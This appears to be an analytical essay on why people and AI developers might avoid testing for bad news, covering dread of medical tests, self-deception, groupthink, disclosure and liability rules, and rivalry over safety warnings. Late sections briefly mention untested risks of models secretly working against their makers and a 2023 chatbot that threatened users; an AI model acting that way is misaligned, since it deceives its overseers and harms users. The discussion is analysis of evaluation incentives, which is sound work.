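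Suppose a woman has probability p of being sick and goes on planning for a healthy life. If she doesn't take the test, she enjoys looking forward to good health, which is worth δ, whether or not she is really sick. If she takes it, she loses that enjoyment with probability p, but with the same probability she avoids the loss Ω from planning badly. If the test costs C, its total value to her is therefore

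p(Ω − δ) − C.

If δ is larger than Ω, she refuses even a free test. If δ is smaller, the test becomes more valuable as her risk rises. This fits Oster and colleagues' observation that people were more likely to take the test as their symptoms developed.

The difference between the two theories matters to anyone who hopes to change people's minds with true information. Kőszegi's patient, like Chen's, accepts what the doctor tells her even though it hurts, but the patient in the optimal-expectations theory may be able to ignore it, at least until she takes a test that leaves no room for doubt.

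Both theories show that dread could make people refuse the test, but not whether a realistic amount of dread would be enough. *Anticipation of Deteriorating Health and Information Avoidance* (Schünemann, Strulik and Trimborn, 2020) investigates this by simulating the life of a 20-year-old American man who decides how much to spend, save and invest in his health. Expecting to be ill later makes him enjoy life less now. The size of this effect is based on a study in which an HIV diagnosis lowered people's health-related quality of life by 8% before they had symptoms, when there was essentially no effective treatment. The simulated man has a 50% chance of a disease that starts at 40 and kills him at 60, when he would otherwise die at 77.

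A simulated man who doesn't anticipate illness always takes a free test. One who does anticipate it refuses, and Schünemann and colleagues estimate that he would pay about $130,000, or five years' wages, to avoid the test. But he can also choose what to believe, and he is happiest believing that he has no chance of getting the disease. If he put his risk at the true figure of 50%, he would narrowly prefer to take the test, so in this simulation dread leads him to refuse only because he is also in denial.

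The $130,000 is a prediction, since nobody paid it. Its accuracy also depends on whether a reaction to HIV is a good guide to how people would react to Huntington's.

### Free tests in Chinese villages

Huntington's is an extreme case because it is both certain to develop and incurable. *Information Avoidance and Medical Screening* (Meng and Song, 2018) describes a field experiment on two more common diseases, with 1,195 people from ten villages in a rural county of Beijing. Working with a local hospital, the researchers invited villagers who did not have diabetes to a free basic medical examination. Before offering anyone a further test, they asked people to estimate their chance of having the disease.

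In five of the villages, each person drew one of three sealed envelopes. The voucher inside offered a diabetes test for free, for 10 yuan, or for 30 yuan, the hospital's normal price. Between 216 and 229 people received each offer.

The other five villages provide a better test of dread. Nurses had already taken everyone's blood for a free blood count. The researchers then offered each person one more free test on the same blood, randomly selecting either a diabetes test (255 people) or a test for cancer risk (276 people). Anyone who agreed would get the result by text message a few days later, without another needle or a second trip.

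The published version of *Information Avoidance and Medical Screening* reports that some people still refused the test. When the test had a price, people who thought their risk was low and people who thought it was high both dropped out as the price rose. Meng and Song report that this avoidance was stronger for the more severe disease. They estimate that people gave the pleasure or distress of anticipation about half as much weight as what would actually happen to them.

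Using that estimate, we can set δ to one half in the formula from Oster and colleagues. A person would then refuse a free test if she would lose less by planning wrongly for illness than half of what good health is worth to her. That would be a large effect, since for many diseases a person can plan badly and still lose much less than that. But the estimate assumes that the theory is correct, and it is less direct evidence than the refusals themselves.

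Meng and Song registered the experiment in June 2018, about two years after they had finished offering the tests, so the registration can't show that they chose their analysis before they saw the data.

### Is it really dread?

When the Huntington's researchers asked participants why they hadn't taken the test, 60% said that they preferred to live with uncertainty. Only 20% said that the financial cost was an important reason, and 8% said that about the time it takes. People don't always know their own motives, but a comparison between Canada and the United States supports these answers. Canadians have national health care and needn't worry about losing their insurance after a bad result, yet only about 7% of them took the test before showing symptoms, compared with 5% of Americans. The two countries differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

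People's behavior once they knew they had symptoms is more revealing. About 30% of those in the study who acknowledged symptoms had taken the test, and in another study 75% of people who noticed symptoms before being tested went on to take it. The test was no cheaper by then, and they had less to learn from it. This is hard to explain if cost had stopped them earlier, but it makes sense if they had been avoiding bad news, which they now already knew. Some may have wanted proof of the disease for a practical reason, such as a disability claim, but they would still have had to pay for the test.

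The Chinese experiment removed nearly all the cost of testing for people whose blood nurses had already taken, but not the cost of what might come next. Schünemann and colleagues simulated women at risk of hereditary breast and ovarian cancer and assumed that an effective treatment was available. In the simulation, a woman on an average wage took the test and got treated if she needed to. A woman below a certain wage couldn't afford treatment without giving up too much else, so she preferred not to know, even though the test was free. Fear and poverty would each partly explain her refusal.

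People may also refuse a test because they judge, sensibly, that they can do nothing about the result. Someone who felt no dread would then be indifferent to the test, and a small inconvenience would put her off. The very low rate of testing for Huntington's is therefore weaker evidence of dread than it first appears, although the result does matter for decisions about work and money. Diabetes is a better case, because people can treat it and benefit from finding it early. Indifference also can't explain why some people paid to stay ignorant in the herpes experiment that Golman and colleagues describe.

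Distrust is harder to rule out. A villager may doubt the hospital's results or suspect that it wants to sell him treatment. The two groups that received free offers dealt with the same hospital and had given blood in the same way, so general distrust of the hospital wouldn't explain why more people avoided one test than the other. It could still explain why some people refused both kinds. The tests differed in quality as well as in how frightening they were. The diabetes test measured blood sugar, which defines the disease, while the cancer test measured a protein that only indicates risk. Some people may have turned down the cancer test because they didn't think it would tell them much.

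*Scared to Death*, a conference paper on screening for type 2 diabetes, tries to weigh several of these explanations together. It combines a large survey of older Americans with measurements of their blood sugar and other health data. Money, time, anxiety and people's expectations about their health all mattered. Anxious people went to the doctor less, and were also more likely to avoid the test when they did go. The survey didn't measure anxiety about test results directly, so the analysis uses general pessimism instead. But a pessimist might skip a test because he thinks treatment won't work.

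Dread very likely stops some people from taking useful tests, but how many is much less certain. In two American studies that Kőszegi cites, researchers offered free and anonymous genetic results to people at high risk of cancer. In one, 40% declined a test for breast and ovarian cancer, and in the other, 57% declined to learn their result for a type of colon cancer. Kőszegi sees no practical reason for them to refuse, though he doesn't claim that the evidence that anxiety is the cause is beyond dispute.

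Fewer people refuse when refusing would lose them money. In a study in Malawi that Oster and colleagues cite, 20% of people didn't collect their HIV results even though the researchers would have paid them to, and even smaller shares paid to stay ignorant in the herpes experiment. These figures are probably better evidence of strong aversion, because a payment should be enough to persuade people who are merely busy or indifferent. But they would leave out anyone whose dread was mild enough for a few dollars to overcome.

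## Can a company dread bad news?

A company has no feelings, so anticipatory utility can affect its decision to test only through the people who work there. Someone with influence over the decision would have to expect to feel worse after a bad result, apart from any effect on profits. That distress would have to outweigh the benefit of knowing, as it does for Kőszegi's anxious patient. Colleagues who felt differently would also have to be unable or unwilling to run the test anyway.

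Dread of bad news could keep a company from testing if a founder decides alone, if staff protect comforting beliefs about their own work, or if denial spreads until hardly anyone thinks the test is worth running.

### A founder who decides alone

If one person, such as a founder, decides whether to test, the theory of the anxious patient applies almost unchanged. The founder's "prospects" are whatever he looks forward to, such as the company succeeding or his life's work doing good.

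People also avoid bad news about things other than their health. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) describes two experiments in which researchers told people how they ranked in intelligence or, in one experiment, attractiveness. People changed their beliefs less after bad news than after good news, and a significant fraction paid to avoid learning their exact score. Neither happened when the researchers assigned the ranks at random, so people seem to have been protecting their view of themselves. Professionals with money at stake can be biased in a similar way. Mutual fund managers traded more boldly after a good year but didn't become more cautious after a bad one.

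It is less clear that a dangerous capability would hurt a founder's pride. A model that can break into well-defended systems is also evidence that his company is very good at building models. The result would distress him mainly if his self-respect depended on the model being harmless.

A founder who dreaded bad news at a large developer such as OpenAI would also have to stop its safety leaders and testing staff from looking for dangerous capabilities. One person's dread could more easily prevent testing at a small company, or at a larger one where the founder declines to pay for a testing team.

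### Staff who need to believe in their work

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs, which they can reduce by changing their beliefs. In 1982 the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens used this idea to explain why people in hazardous jobs neglect safety equipment. According to the summary in FEE's *Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996), workers accept a dangerous job for the higher pay, later come to believe that it is safe, and so don't bother to protect themselves.

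An example with invented numbers shows why a sensible person might do this. Suppose a worker has a 10% chance each year of an accident as bad as losing $100,000. This year he can do nothing about the risk, and worrying about it is as bad as losing $3,000. Next year, equipment that prevents the accident may go on sale for $6,000. He will buy it and be $4,000 better off on average if he still believes the job is dangerous, but he won't buy it if he has persuaded himself that the job is safe.

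With F for the cost of the fear, p for the risk, H for the harm, k for the price of the equipment and π for the chance that it becomes available, he prefers the comforting belief if

F > π(pH − k).

Here that means $3,000 > π × $4,000, where π is the chance that the equipment arrives, so he deceives himself if π is below 75%. His false belief harms him only if he could do something useful with a true one.

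For an engineer at an AI company, an evaluation would be like the safety equipment. If she has already persuaded herself that the model can't do serious harm, the evaluation looks like a waste of time. She would turn it down without dread, because persuading herself had already removed the fear. So asking staff whether they are afraid of a result might miss the people this theory describes.

*Crime and Punishment Again* (Dickens, 1986) starts from experiments in which adults forbade children to play with a very attractive toy, threatening some with mild punishment and others with severe. When the adults withdrew the threat weeks later, the children who had faced the severe threat were more likely to play with the toy. The usual interpretation is that the children who had faced the mild threat had needed a reason of their own to obey, and had decided that they didn't like the toy much.

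In Dickens's model, people feel uneasy about staying honest unless honesty is clearly the better choice. They can relieve the unease by deciding that crime isn't very rewarding, and they keep that belief when a real opportunity comes along. In his worked example, raising the penalty from 1,043 units to 1,500 makes that belief unnecessary, so the share of later opportunities for crime that people take rises from 4% to about a third.

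The same reasoning would apply to AI staff. Someone who took the job to do good may have a much greater need to believe that the models are safe than someone who works on risky models for a huge salary, because the salary is an obvious reason to be there even if the models are dangerous. This is speculative, and people with ethical motives may also be the ones who push hardest for testing.

Evidence from ordinary workplaces is mixed. *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (2023) cites Akerlof and Dickens for the finding that well-educated people who worked with hazardous chemicals significantly underestimated the risks. But workers in general do notice danger. According to Econlib, 24% of workers in the safest industries considered their jobs dangerous, compared with 100% in the most dangerous ones, such as logging. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (Viscusi and O'Connor, 1984) cites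 earlier work in which workers who saw risks in their jobs also received higher pay for them. A logger can know that his job is dangerous and still underestimate how dangerous, so these findings don't rule out some self-deception.

Where workers do misjudge risks, habit may explain it better than dread. In *Behavioral Economics and Research on Workplace Injuries*, Seabury and colleagues review studies of construction workers and railway shunters who underestimated the risks of routine tasks and overestimated those of unfamiliar or notorious ones. The 915 Norwegian oil platform workers in one survey most often associated risk with disasters and major accidents. If they had been choosing beliefs for comfort, we would expect them to have played down disasters first.

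AI staff have less chance than loggers to correct a comforting belief, because loggers see their colleagues get hurt. AI staff may be more like the physicists who judged whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could destroy the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article, argues that cognitive dissonance would put those physicists under enormous pressure to believe that it couldn't. They had a strong motive to believe the collider was safe, but they were also right, as it has since run for years without harm. Even after finding a motive for someone's belief, we still have to check whether the belief is true.

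### How denial spreads

Even if each employee is only slightly inclined to ignore bad news, the group may be much more inclined to. Bénabou argues that one person's denial can make others more likely to deny it too, depending on whether the first person's denial hurts them.

Suppose a team is building a product that has an 80% chance of being good and a 20% chance of being harmful. Each member decides whether to keep working on it, and loses 1 if he does. If everyone continues, each member eventually gains 10 from a good product or loses 10 from a harmful one. A fifth of that gain or loss comes from his own work and the rest from his colleagues'. While he waits, he also feels hope or dread about the outcome he expects, and this feeling counts a quarter as much as the outcome itself.

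Now everyone receives a warning that the product is harmful. A member can accept the warning and stop work, or explain it away and continue. The table shows his total payoff, calculated from Bénabou's equations with these invented numbers.

| | He accepts the warning | He denies it |
|---|---|---|
| His colleagues accept it | 0 | −0.5 |
| His colleagues deny it | −10 | −9.5 |

If he and his colleagues all accept the warning, everyone stops and nobody loses anything. If he alone denies it, he loses 3 units, 1 in effort and 2 in damage to himself. The pleasure of looking forward to a gain of 10 is worth only 2.5, so he does better to accept the warning.

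If his colleagues deny the warning, he loses 8 from their work whatever he does. If he accepts the warning, he loses another 2 from dreading that loss, for a total of −10. If he joins them in denying it, he loses 11 in effort and damage but gains 1.5 from hope, for a total of −9.5, so he is slightly better off in denial. The hope adds only 1.5 because he knows that he tends to explain warnings away, and so he still gives the product just an 80% chance of being good. Everyone would be far better off if they all accepted the warning, but nobody gains by accepting it first.

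Bénabou writes θH for the value of everyone carrying on when the product is good, and θL for its value when the product is bad. Denial is contagious if θL is negative, as it is here, and self-limiting if θL is positive. If carrying on with the bad product were still worth 2 to each member, a realist would gain 1.6 from his colleagues' stubbornness instead of losing 8, which would make the truth easier to accept. Bénabou's example of the positive case is a bank whose staff issue ordinary mortgages, which usually stay profitable in a mild recession. But at a bank that has bet heavily on risky assets, each colleague who ignores the warning signs makes the coming losses worse.

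For some strengths of hope and dread, the same group can settle into either realism or denial if

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL),

where q is the chance that the product is good and α is the share of a member's outcome that depends on his own work. The left side is the basic temptation to deny, and the right side is the damage that other people's denial does to him. In the example, the left side is 0.2 × 20 = 4 and the right side is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so both outcomes are possible.

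Refusing to run a test is different from denying a warning, and Bénabou has a second model for people who choose whether to learn the truth at all. Suppose a model is equally likely to be harmless or dangerous. An employee's outcome is worth 100 if it is harmless and 64 if it is dangerous and the company reacts in time. Not knowing beforehand would reduce the bad outcome by 4. With the same square-root curve as in the earlier patient example, finding out is worth 9 and not finding out is worth √80, or 8.94, so he wants to know. But if his colleagues stay ignorant and their mistakes reduce the bad outcome by another 28, finding out is worth 8 and not finding out is worth √66, or 8.12, so he prefers not to know because the truth has become more frightening.

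This second model fits an AI company less well than it first appears, because it has each person decide separately whether to learn, while a dangerous-capability evaluation can inform a whole company at once. If one team runs it and circulates the result, everyone else has to deal with it. Bénabou himself thinks that people in organisations often can't avoid information and have to decide what to do with it, so denial may be a bigger problem than avoidance.

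Attitudes also spread more easily from managers to workers than the other way round, because a worker may lose his job if his manager ignores a danger, while the manager loses little if one worker is too optimistic. Under the right conditions, workers whose manager always denies bad news will deny it too, even if they would have accepted it under someone else. A founder who denies bad news could therefore prevent a test without forbidding it.

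Whether this applies to AI companies depends on who gets hurt. If a dangerous model would mostly harm strangers while the staff kept their jobs and money, θL could be positive for the staff, and denial wouldn't be contagious. That wouldn't be reassuring, because they could admit the danger and carry on anyway. Denial would spread if the staff expected to suffer too, through lawsuits, worthless shares or a catastrophe that affected everyone, or if they cared enough about the strangers.

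Bénabou expects groupthink to be strongest in ventures with new technology, large profits and a small chance of disaster, especially if people can't easily leave. Enron's employees had on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock. AI researchers with offers from rival companies can leave more easily, though shares they can't yet sell might keep them where they are.

When Bénabou published the theory, nobody had formally studied this kind of self-deception across a whole firm or market. He relied on case studies and official investigations, including those of NASA's shuttle accidents and Enron. The most persuasive data he cites show that mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers or analysts of other industries to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble. They were spending their own money, so they seem to have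 believed in the market they were selling.

### Companies that advertise danger

The leading AI developers don't behave much like people who can't bear to think about danger. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software (Ding, 2026, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*). The company restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders fix the affected systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

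By September he was giving his own warnings. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that the heads of both companies had called the most advanced American models dangerous and wanted regulation and independent tests before release. They had described alarming scenarios in essays, social media posts and speeches at the United Nations. Experts and former government evaluators thought the companies were also seeking public favour and influence over the rules, while both hoped to sell shares to the public.

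Altman's remark matters because Anthropic may have welcomed the Mythos result as publicity. If so, its willingness to look for that result is weak evidence that it would look for an unwelcome one. If the company really regarded the result as bad news, its conduct is good evidence against dread. Both could be partly true, since finding flaws in important software is both alarming and impressive.

In Ding's model, however, a company's warning about a hazard also suggests to a rival that the company is ahead, and the rival may speed up its own research. The companies with the most valuable leads therefore have the strongest reason to keep quiet. The model begins after a company has found evidence of danger, so it explains why companies do or don't disclose that evidence, but not why they looked for it.

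Perhaps a company can tolerate general alarm but not a specific finding that obliges it to act. It can say that AI could be catastrophic without committing itself to anything, but a finding that a particular model has crossed a specific threshold can delay a release. Similarly, Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that although many industry leaders now think the risk of losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify slowing down, companies' safety claims are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove.

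The record doesn't fit this idea very well either. OpenAI restricted its own staff's work after evaluating Astra. Cotra notes that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had reported slowing a form of training to improve safety after a series of incidents. Both companies disclosed specific problems that had real consequences.

So dread is a poor general explanation of how these two companies behave, at least in cybersecurity. It could still affect tests whose bad results would impress few customers, such as tests for whether a model is secretly working against its makers. The evidence on this kind of risk is weaker, as we would expect if companies dreaded bad results, but Cotra gives the simpler reason that researchers have no settled methods for measuring it. The dread theory also becomes impossible to disprove if silence counts as dread and loud warnings count as a way of hiding it.

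### What it would take to measure dread

No study seems to have measured anticipatory utility in AI companies. To measure it, a researcher would first have to find out who can actually order or block an evaluation, since other people's feelings matter only if they influence these decision-makers. The researcher would then need to record what result the decision-makers expected, how they thought they would feel about it, and how much of their wealth and reputation depended on it.

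A researcher could also pay staff for accurate forecasts of how their own company's next model and a rival's will score on evaluations. If staff underestimated the danger only in their own model, that would suggest wishful thinking, particularly if outsiders with the same information didn't do the same. But staff might know more about their own model, so the researcher would have to compare the forecasts with the results.

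The most direct way to measure dread would be to offer decision-makers a real result they hadn't yet seen, free and in private, with no duty to act on it. We could confidently call it dread only if some of them turned the offer down or paid not to see the result. This would be hard to arrange, because results about dangerous capabilities rarely come without obligations, and a company that dreaded the answer would be unlikely to let the researcher in.

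## What other reasons do developers have for not looking, and how could one tell them apart?

A company that feels no dread may still prefer not to know what its model can do. It may have to publish a bad result, explain it in court or delay a product because of it, and the news may help a competitor. These reasons all depend on what other people find out or on what the company then has to do. They would disappear if the company could see the result privately and were free to ignore it, but dread would remain.

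### When companies must publish what they find

Requiring companies to publish everything they know about the dangers of their products gives them less reason to look for those dangers, even though the requirement would seem to benefit customers. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyzes when this effect matters.

In their model, each firm sells a different product and doesn't know how much harm the product does. A firm can pay to find out, and testing costs some firms more than others. Customers suffer the harm themselves, so they buy only if the product is worth more to them than its price plus the harm they expect. If a firm says nothing, customers can't tell whether it ran a test.

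This example uses invented numbers. A product is equally likely to be harmless or to do each customer 8 units of harm. It costs nothing to make, and if it were harmless, demand would fall in a straight line from ten customers at a price of 0 to none at a price of 10. The most profit a firm can make is (10 − h)²/4, where h is the harm that customers expect. The test costs 3 for a third of firms, 7 for another third, and 20 for the rest.

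| | Firms must publish results | Firms may stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Harm customers expect from a silent firm | 4 | 6 |
| Profit after good news | 25 | 25 |
| Profit after bad news | 1 | 4 |
| Profit without a test | 9 | 4 |
| Value of the test to the firm | 4 | 10.5 |
| Share of firms that test | One third | Two thirds |

If firms must publish, a test gives an even chance of earning 25 or 1. That averages 13, which is 4 more than the 9 an untested firm earns, so only the firms whose tests cost 3 run them.

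If firms may stay silent, those facing a cost of 7 test as well. Firms that get good news announce it. Customers can't distinguish firms that get bad news and keep quiet from firms that never tested. Half of the silent firms have a harmful product and half have an average one, so customers expect a harm of 6 from any silent firm. A test gives a firm an even chance of earning 25 or 4, an average of 14.5, while an untested firm earns only 4.

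The right to stay silent therefore adds 6.5 to the value of a test. Only 1.5 of this comes from hiding bad news. The other 5 comes from customers' suspicion of silent firms, which makes it more costly to have nothing good to announce. In general, with π(h) for the firm's profit and hₛ for the harm that customers expect from a silent firm, a test is worth

E[π(h)] − π(E[h])

if the firm must publish, and

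E[max(π(h) − π(hₛ), 0)]

if it may stay silent. Polinsky and Shavell prove that the second amount is always larger.

A firm can hide bad news by staying silent only because some other firms really haven't tested their products. If customers knew that every firm had tested its product, they would assume the worst of any firm that said nothing. The many gaps in AI developers' public record could let a company hide bad news in the same way.

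More testing isn't always better for society, because some of the extra results stay hidden and the tests cost money. In the example, customers' gains from the products, minus the harm and the cost of testing, average 14.5 per firm when firms must publish and 13.2 when they may stay silent. But if the test cost 4.2 for firms in both of the two groups with cheaper tests, a duty to publish would stop all testing, and allowing silence would be slightly better for society, at 13.7 against 13.5. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better, but they couldn't find a simple condition for when each one is.

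### How the answer depends on liability

So far the firm doesn't have to compensate anyone for harm. Under a negligence rule, it would pay only if it took too little care in making the product. Firms in the model take enough care to avoid paying, so the right to stay silent still encourages testing.

Under strict liability, the firm pays for all the harm its product does, however careful it was. Customers expect full compensation, so they don't mind whether the product is dangerous, and a duty to publish makes no difference. The firm still wants to know how much harm the product does so that it can set the right price. In the example, knowing this is worth 4 to the firm with or without a duty to publish, so only the third of firms for which testing is cheapest will test.

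Polinsky and Shavell's negligence rule covers only the care a firm takes before it learns how harmful its product is. A court might also consider what an AI company knew about its model at release. If so, a test could turn what would have been an accident into negligence, which would give the company a reason not to test.

The model also assumes that the customers are the victims. This fits a drug with side effects much better than it fits an AI system that helps a stranger attack a hospital's computers. Some customers may even like an AI system more after learning that it is very good at finding security flaws. For an AI company, the equivalent of lost sales would have to come mostly from worried investors, regulators or large clients.

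Strict liability would also be incomplete in practice, since no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Friehe and Schulte, in *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability*, model a firm that faces liability and needs a regulator to approve its product. They find that the firm may have too little reason to learn about the risk if it isn't fully liable for the harm. It may also have too much reason to investigate, whether its liability is full or limited, so a missing test isn't always a loss to society.

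### Records that could end up in court

A bad result can hurt a company even if it is never published, because lawyers who sue the company can demand its internal documents. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that this gives developers in dangerous industries a "perverse incentive" to avoid writing down dangers unless the law requires records. They quote legal advice that if an engineer emails his supervisor about a possible design flaw, the email may count against the company "when a lawsuit arises". They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 appeal case about the Ford Pinto, in which the company lost after its staff had discussed risks in documents that the other side could obtain.

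The engineer in this advice already knows about the flaw. He could avoid creating evidence by telling his supervisor in person, so the advice gives him a reason to hide what he knows rather than to stay ignorant.

A dangerous-capability evaluation is harder to keep out of writing. Testers need logs of what the model did, scores to compare it with earlier models, and usually a report for whoever approves the release. A company that wanted no written evidence could ask a few trusted employees to try the model and describe aloud what they saw. But it would learn much less, and not testing at all would be legally safer still.

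A company can also get into legal trouble for having no records. If its competitors routinely test whether their models can help with biological weapons, a lawyer could argue that any careful developer would have done the same. Fear of lawsuits could therefore discourage testing while it is rare and encourage it once it is normal.

Casper and colleagues don't show that any AI company suppressed or avoided an evaluation for legal reasons. Their closest AI example is Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that sometimes threatened its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. This shows that Microsoft kept information from the public, but it is little evidence of what its engineers investigated or wrote down.

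The leading developers' own publications are evidence against a strong version of this argument. Anthropic has published a list of reasons why its tests might miss dangerous behaviour, which is the sort of document the legal advice warns against. OpenAI said publicly that it couldn't rule out a Critical cyber capability in Astra. Any objections from their lawyers didn't prevent these disclosures.

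### Promises that make knowledge expensive

A developer's promise to respond to a bad test result can also make it more expensive to find out that a model is dangerous. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If the company releases a dangerous model without knowing it, lawsuits and lost trust will cost it $50 million on average. Safeguards costing $30 million would prevent those losses, but the company's safety framework requires it to pause development instead, which would cost $100 million.

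Even a free test is now a bad deal for the company. One time in five, the test replaces a loss of $50 million with one of $100 million, so on average it makes the company $10 million worse off. If the framework required only the safeguards, the test would make it $4 million better off. With p for the chance that the model is dangerous, L for the company's loss if it releases a dangerous model unawares, D for the cost of the promised response and T for the price of the test, the company gains from testing if

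p(L − D) > T.

A weaker promise could therefore lead to more testing, and even improve safety if the company would otherwise release the model without testing it. But if the company would have tested anyway, a weaker promise only reduces the protection that follows a test.

The large developers have weakened their promises. By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, Anthropic had replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors did. OpenAI's updated framework allowed it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in its earlier framework, and Meta had also retreated from its own. One reviewer thought Anthropic's change had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

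Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several of the reviewers are prominent advocates who share its concerns. This is a good reason to treat their grades with caution, but whether a company has removed a promise is easier to check than whether it is doing enough for safety.

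These changes make a bad result less harmful to a company in two ways. The company may be able to choose a less burdensome response, and it can argue that a more burdensome one isn't necessary while its rivals continue. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the institute, this support depended on several well-resourced companies, including some in both the United States and China, stopping together under terms they could verify.

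The companies with the weakest promises test the least, but they should test the most if hard-to-keep promises were the main reason for not testing. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have no published safety framework, and they reported little or no testing for dangerous capabilities. xAI has a framework, but the reviewers found no procedure linking its thresholds to release decisions, and its tests were much thinner than those of the four leading companies. Companies that take these risks seriously probably make more promises and run more tests.

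A very weak promise can also remove the reason to test. In the example, the company gains $4 million from testing because it adds safeguards if the result is bad. If it would release the model unchanged whatever the result, it would gain nothing from testing.

The effect of a strict promise also depends on what the company must do if it hasn't tested. OpenAI restricted its work with Astra because it couldn't rule out a Critical capability, so not knowing didn't exempt it from acting. Suppose the company in the example must likewise pause unless it has shown that the model is safe. Testing would then reduce its chance of losing $100 million from certainty to one in five, so even a very expensive test would be worth running.

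Following one company before and after it weakens its promises would be more informative than comparing different companies. There is little sign so far of the predicted increase in testing, since the Future of Life Institute found no human uplift trials for any company's leading model. But the changes were fairly recent, and a company may expect a dangerous result to slow it down even without a written promise. OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some of their training for safety despite their weaker commitments.

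### Rivals who are listening

Polinsky and Shavell assume that each firm sells a different product, so their analysis leaves out competitors. AI developers build similar models in similar ways, so one company's bad result may tell another something about its own model. Friehe and Schulte have recently studied such problems. *Disclosure depends on who listens* examines disclosures of harm that reach competitors as well as consumers. A later article, which Ding cites, studies how disclosure rules affect the decision to test, including how correlation between the risks of different products matters. If two models are likely to share a danger, a duty to publish might discourage testing even more, because each developer could wait for the other to pay for the test.

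Competitors seem to pay attention to bad news. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration released six million reports of problems with medical devices that it had previously withheld. *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* (Kao and Cunningham, 2026) found that innovation in the affected markets fell by 17%, mostly because firms responded to what they learned about their competitors' products.

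Those firms slowed down, but the rival in Ding's model may speed up when a laboratory publishes evidence that its AI system is dangerous. Advanced projects produce such evidence more often, though the evidence doesn't show how advanced the laboratory's research is, so the rival has to guess whether it is falling behind.

In Ding's numerical example, 70% of laboratories with such evidence are "advanced", meaning they have reached an important milestone but a rival could still catch up. A rival that speeds up gains 10 if the laboratory is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Either way it loses 6, half of which comes from the extra accident risk that the warning has confirmed. So it speeds up only if it is at least 60% sure that the laboratory is advanced.

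If a rival gives chase, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and any other laboratory loses 1, because the advanced one has more of a lead to lose. Issuing a warning gains the laboratory 4, but the work involved, such as checking the evidence and removing details that attackers could use, takes away between 0 and 12.

If the rival never reacted to warnings, both kinds of laboratory would issue them at the same rate. Advanced laboratories would then issue 70% of warnings, so the rival would do better to react. If the rival always reacted, an advanced laboratory would issue a warning only if the work cost less than 1, while any other laboratory would issue one if the work cost less than 3. Advanced laboratories would then issue only 44% of warnings, so the rival would do better to ignore them.

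The outcome lies between these extremes. Exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, which makes the rival indifferent between speeding up and not, and it speeds up after 61% of warnings. Among laboratories with evidence of danger, 18% of the advanced ones issue a warning, compared with 28% of the others. If the work costs 3, a less advanced laboratory issues a warning and an advanced one with the same evidence does not.

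A regulator might try to get more warnings by paying for them. The table shows what happens in Ding's example as the reward rises. The 61% case above already includes a reward of 3.25.

| Reward for a warning | Advanced laboratories that warn | Other laboratories that warn | How often the rival speeds up after a warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
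| 1.725 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

With a larger reward, more laboratories of both kinds publish warnings, but the rival also reacts more often. In the first three rows, advanced laboratories publish exactly 60% of the warnings. Someone who studied only the published warnings would see more of them, from the same mix of laboratories, and could easily miss that the race had sped up.

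Each warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points because people can protect themselves, but a rival that speeds up raises it by 4. Warnings therefore reduce the risk only if the rival speeds up after fewer than three quarters of them. In this example, a modest reward is best, and a large one is worse than having no warnings.

With no reward, voluntary warnings always make an accident less likely, because the laboratory would suffer from an accident too and wouldn't issue a warning if it expected the rival's reaction to cancel the benefit. Ding also considers a confidential channel that reaches defenders but not the rival. In the 61% case, adding this channel cuts the rival's reaction to about 8% of its size under public warnings and makes the reduction in risk more than six times as large, even though a confidential report protects fewer people.

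The numbers are invented, and there is little direct evidence for the central assumption that safety warnings speed up rivals. Ding acknowledges that we can't tell from public records whether Anthropic's announcement of Mythos changed OpenAI's plans. But OpenAI says it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. So at least one developer reacts quickly to news of a competitor's progress, whether or not that news comes from a safety warning.

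Fear of helping a rival gives a laboratory no reason to stay ignorant if it can keep its evidence to itself, but it does if the laboratory must publish. The rival would then know that 70% of warnings come from advanced laboratories and would always speed up. With the same numbers, and if preparing the warning lowers a laboratory's payoff by 6 on average, finding evidence of danger would leave an advanced laboratory 5 worse off on average and any other laboratory 3 worse off. These losses may explain why a duty to report could, as Ding notes, change which evaluations companies run.

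### Tests that cost too much or are too dangerous to run

Some tests are not run simply because they are expensive or slow. In the earlier example, the firms that would have to pay 20 to test don't do so under either disclosure rule. A question set is fairly cheap to run on a new model, but a human uplift trial needs recruits, supervision and, for practical biology, a laboratory. By the time the results are ready, the company may have a newer model.

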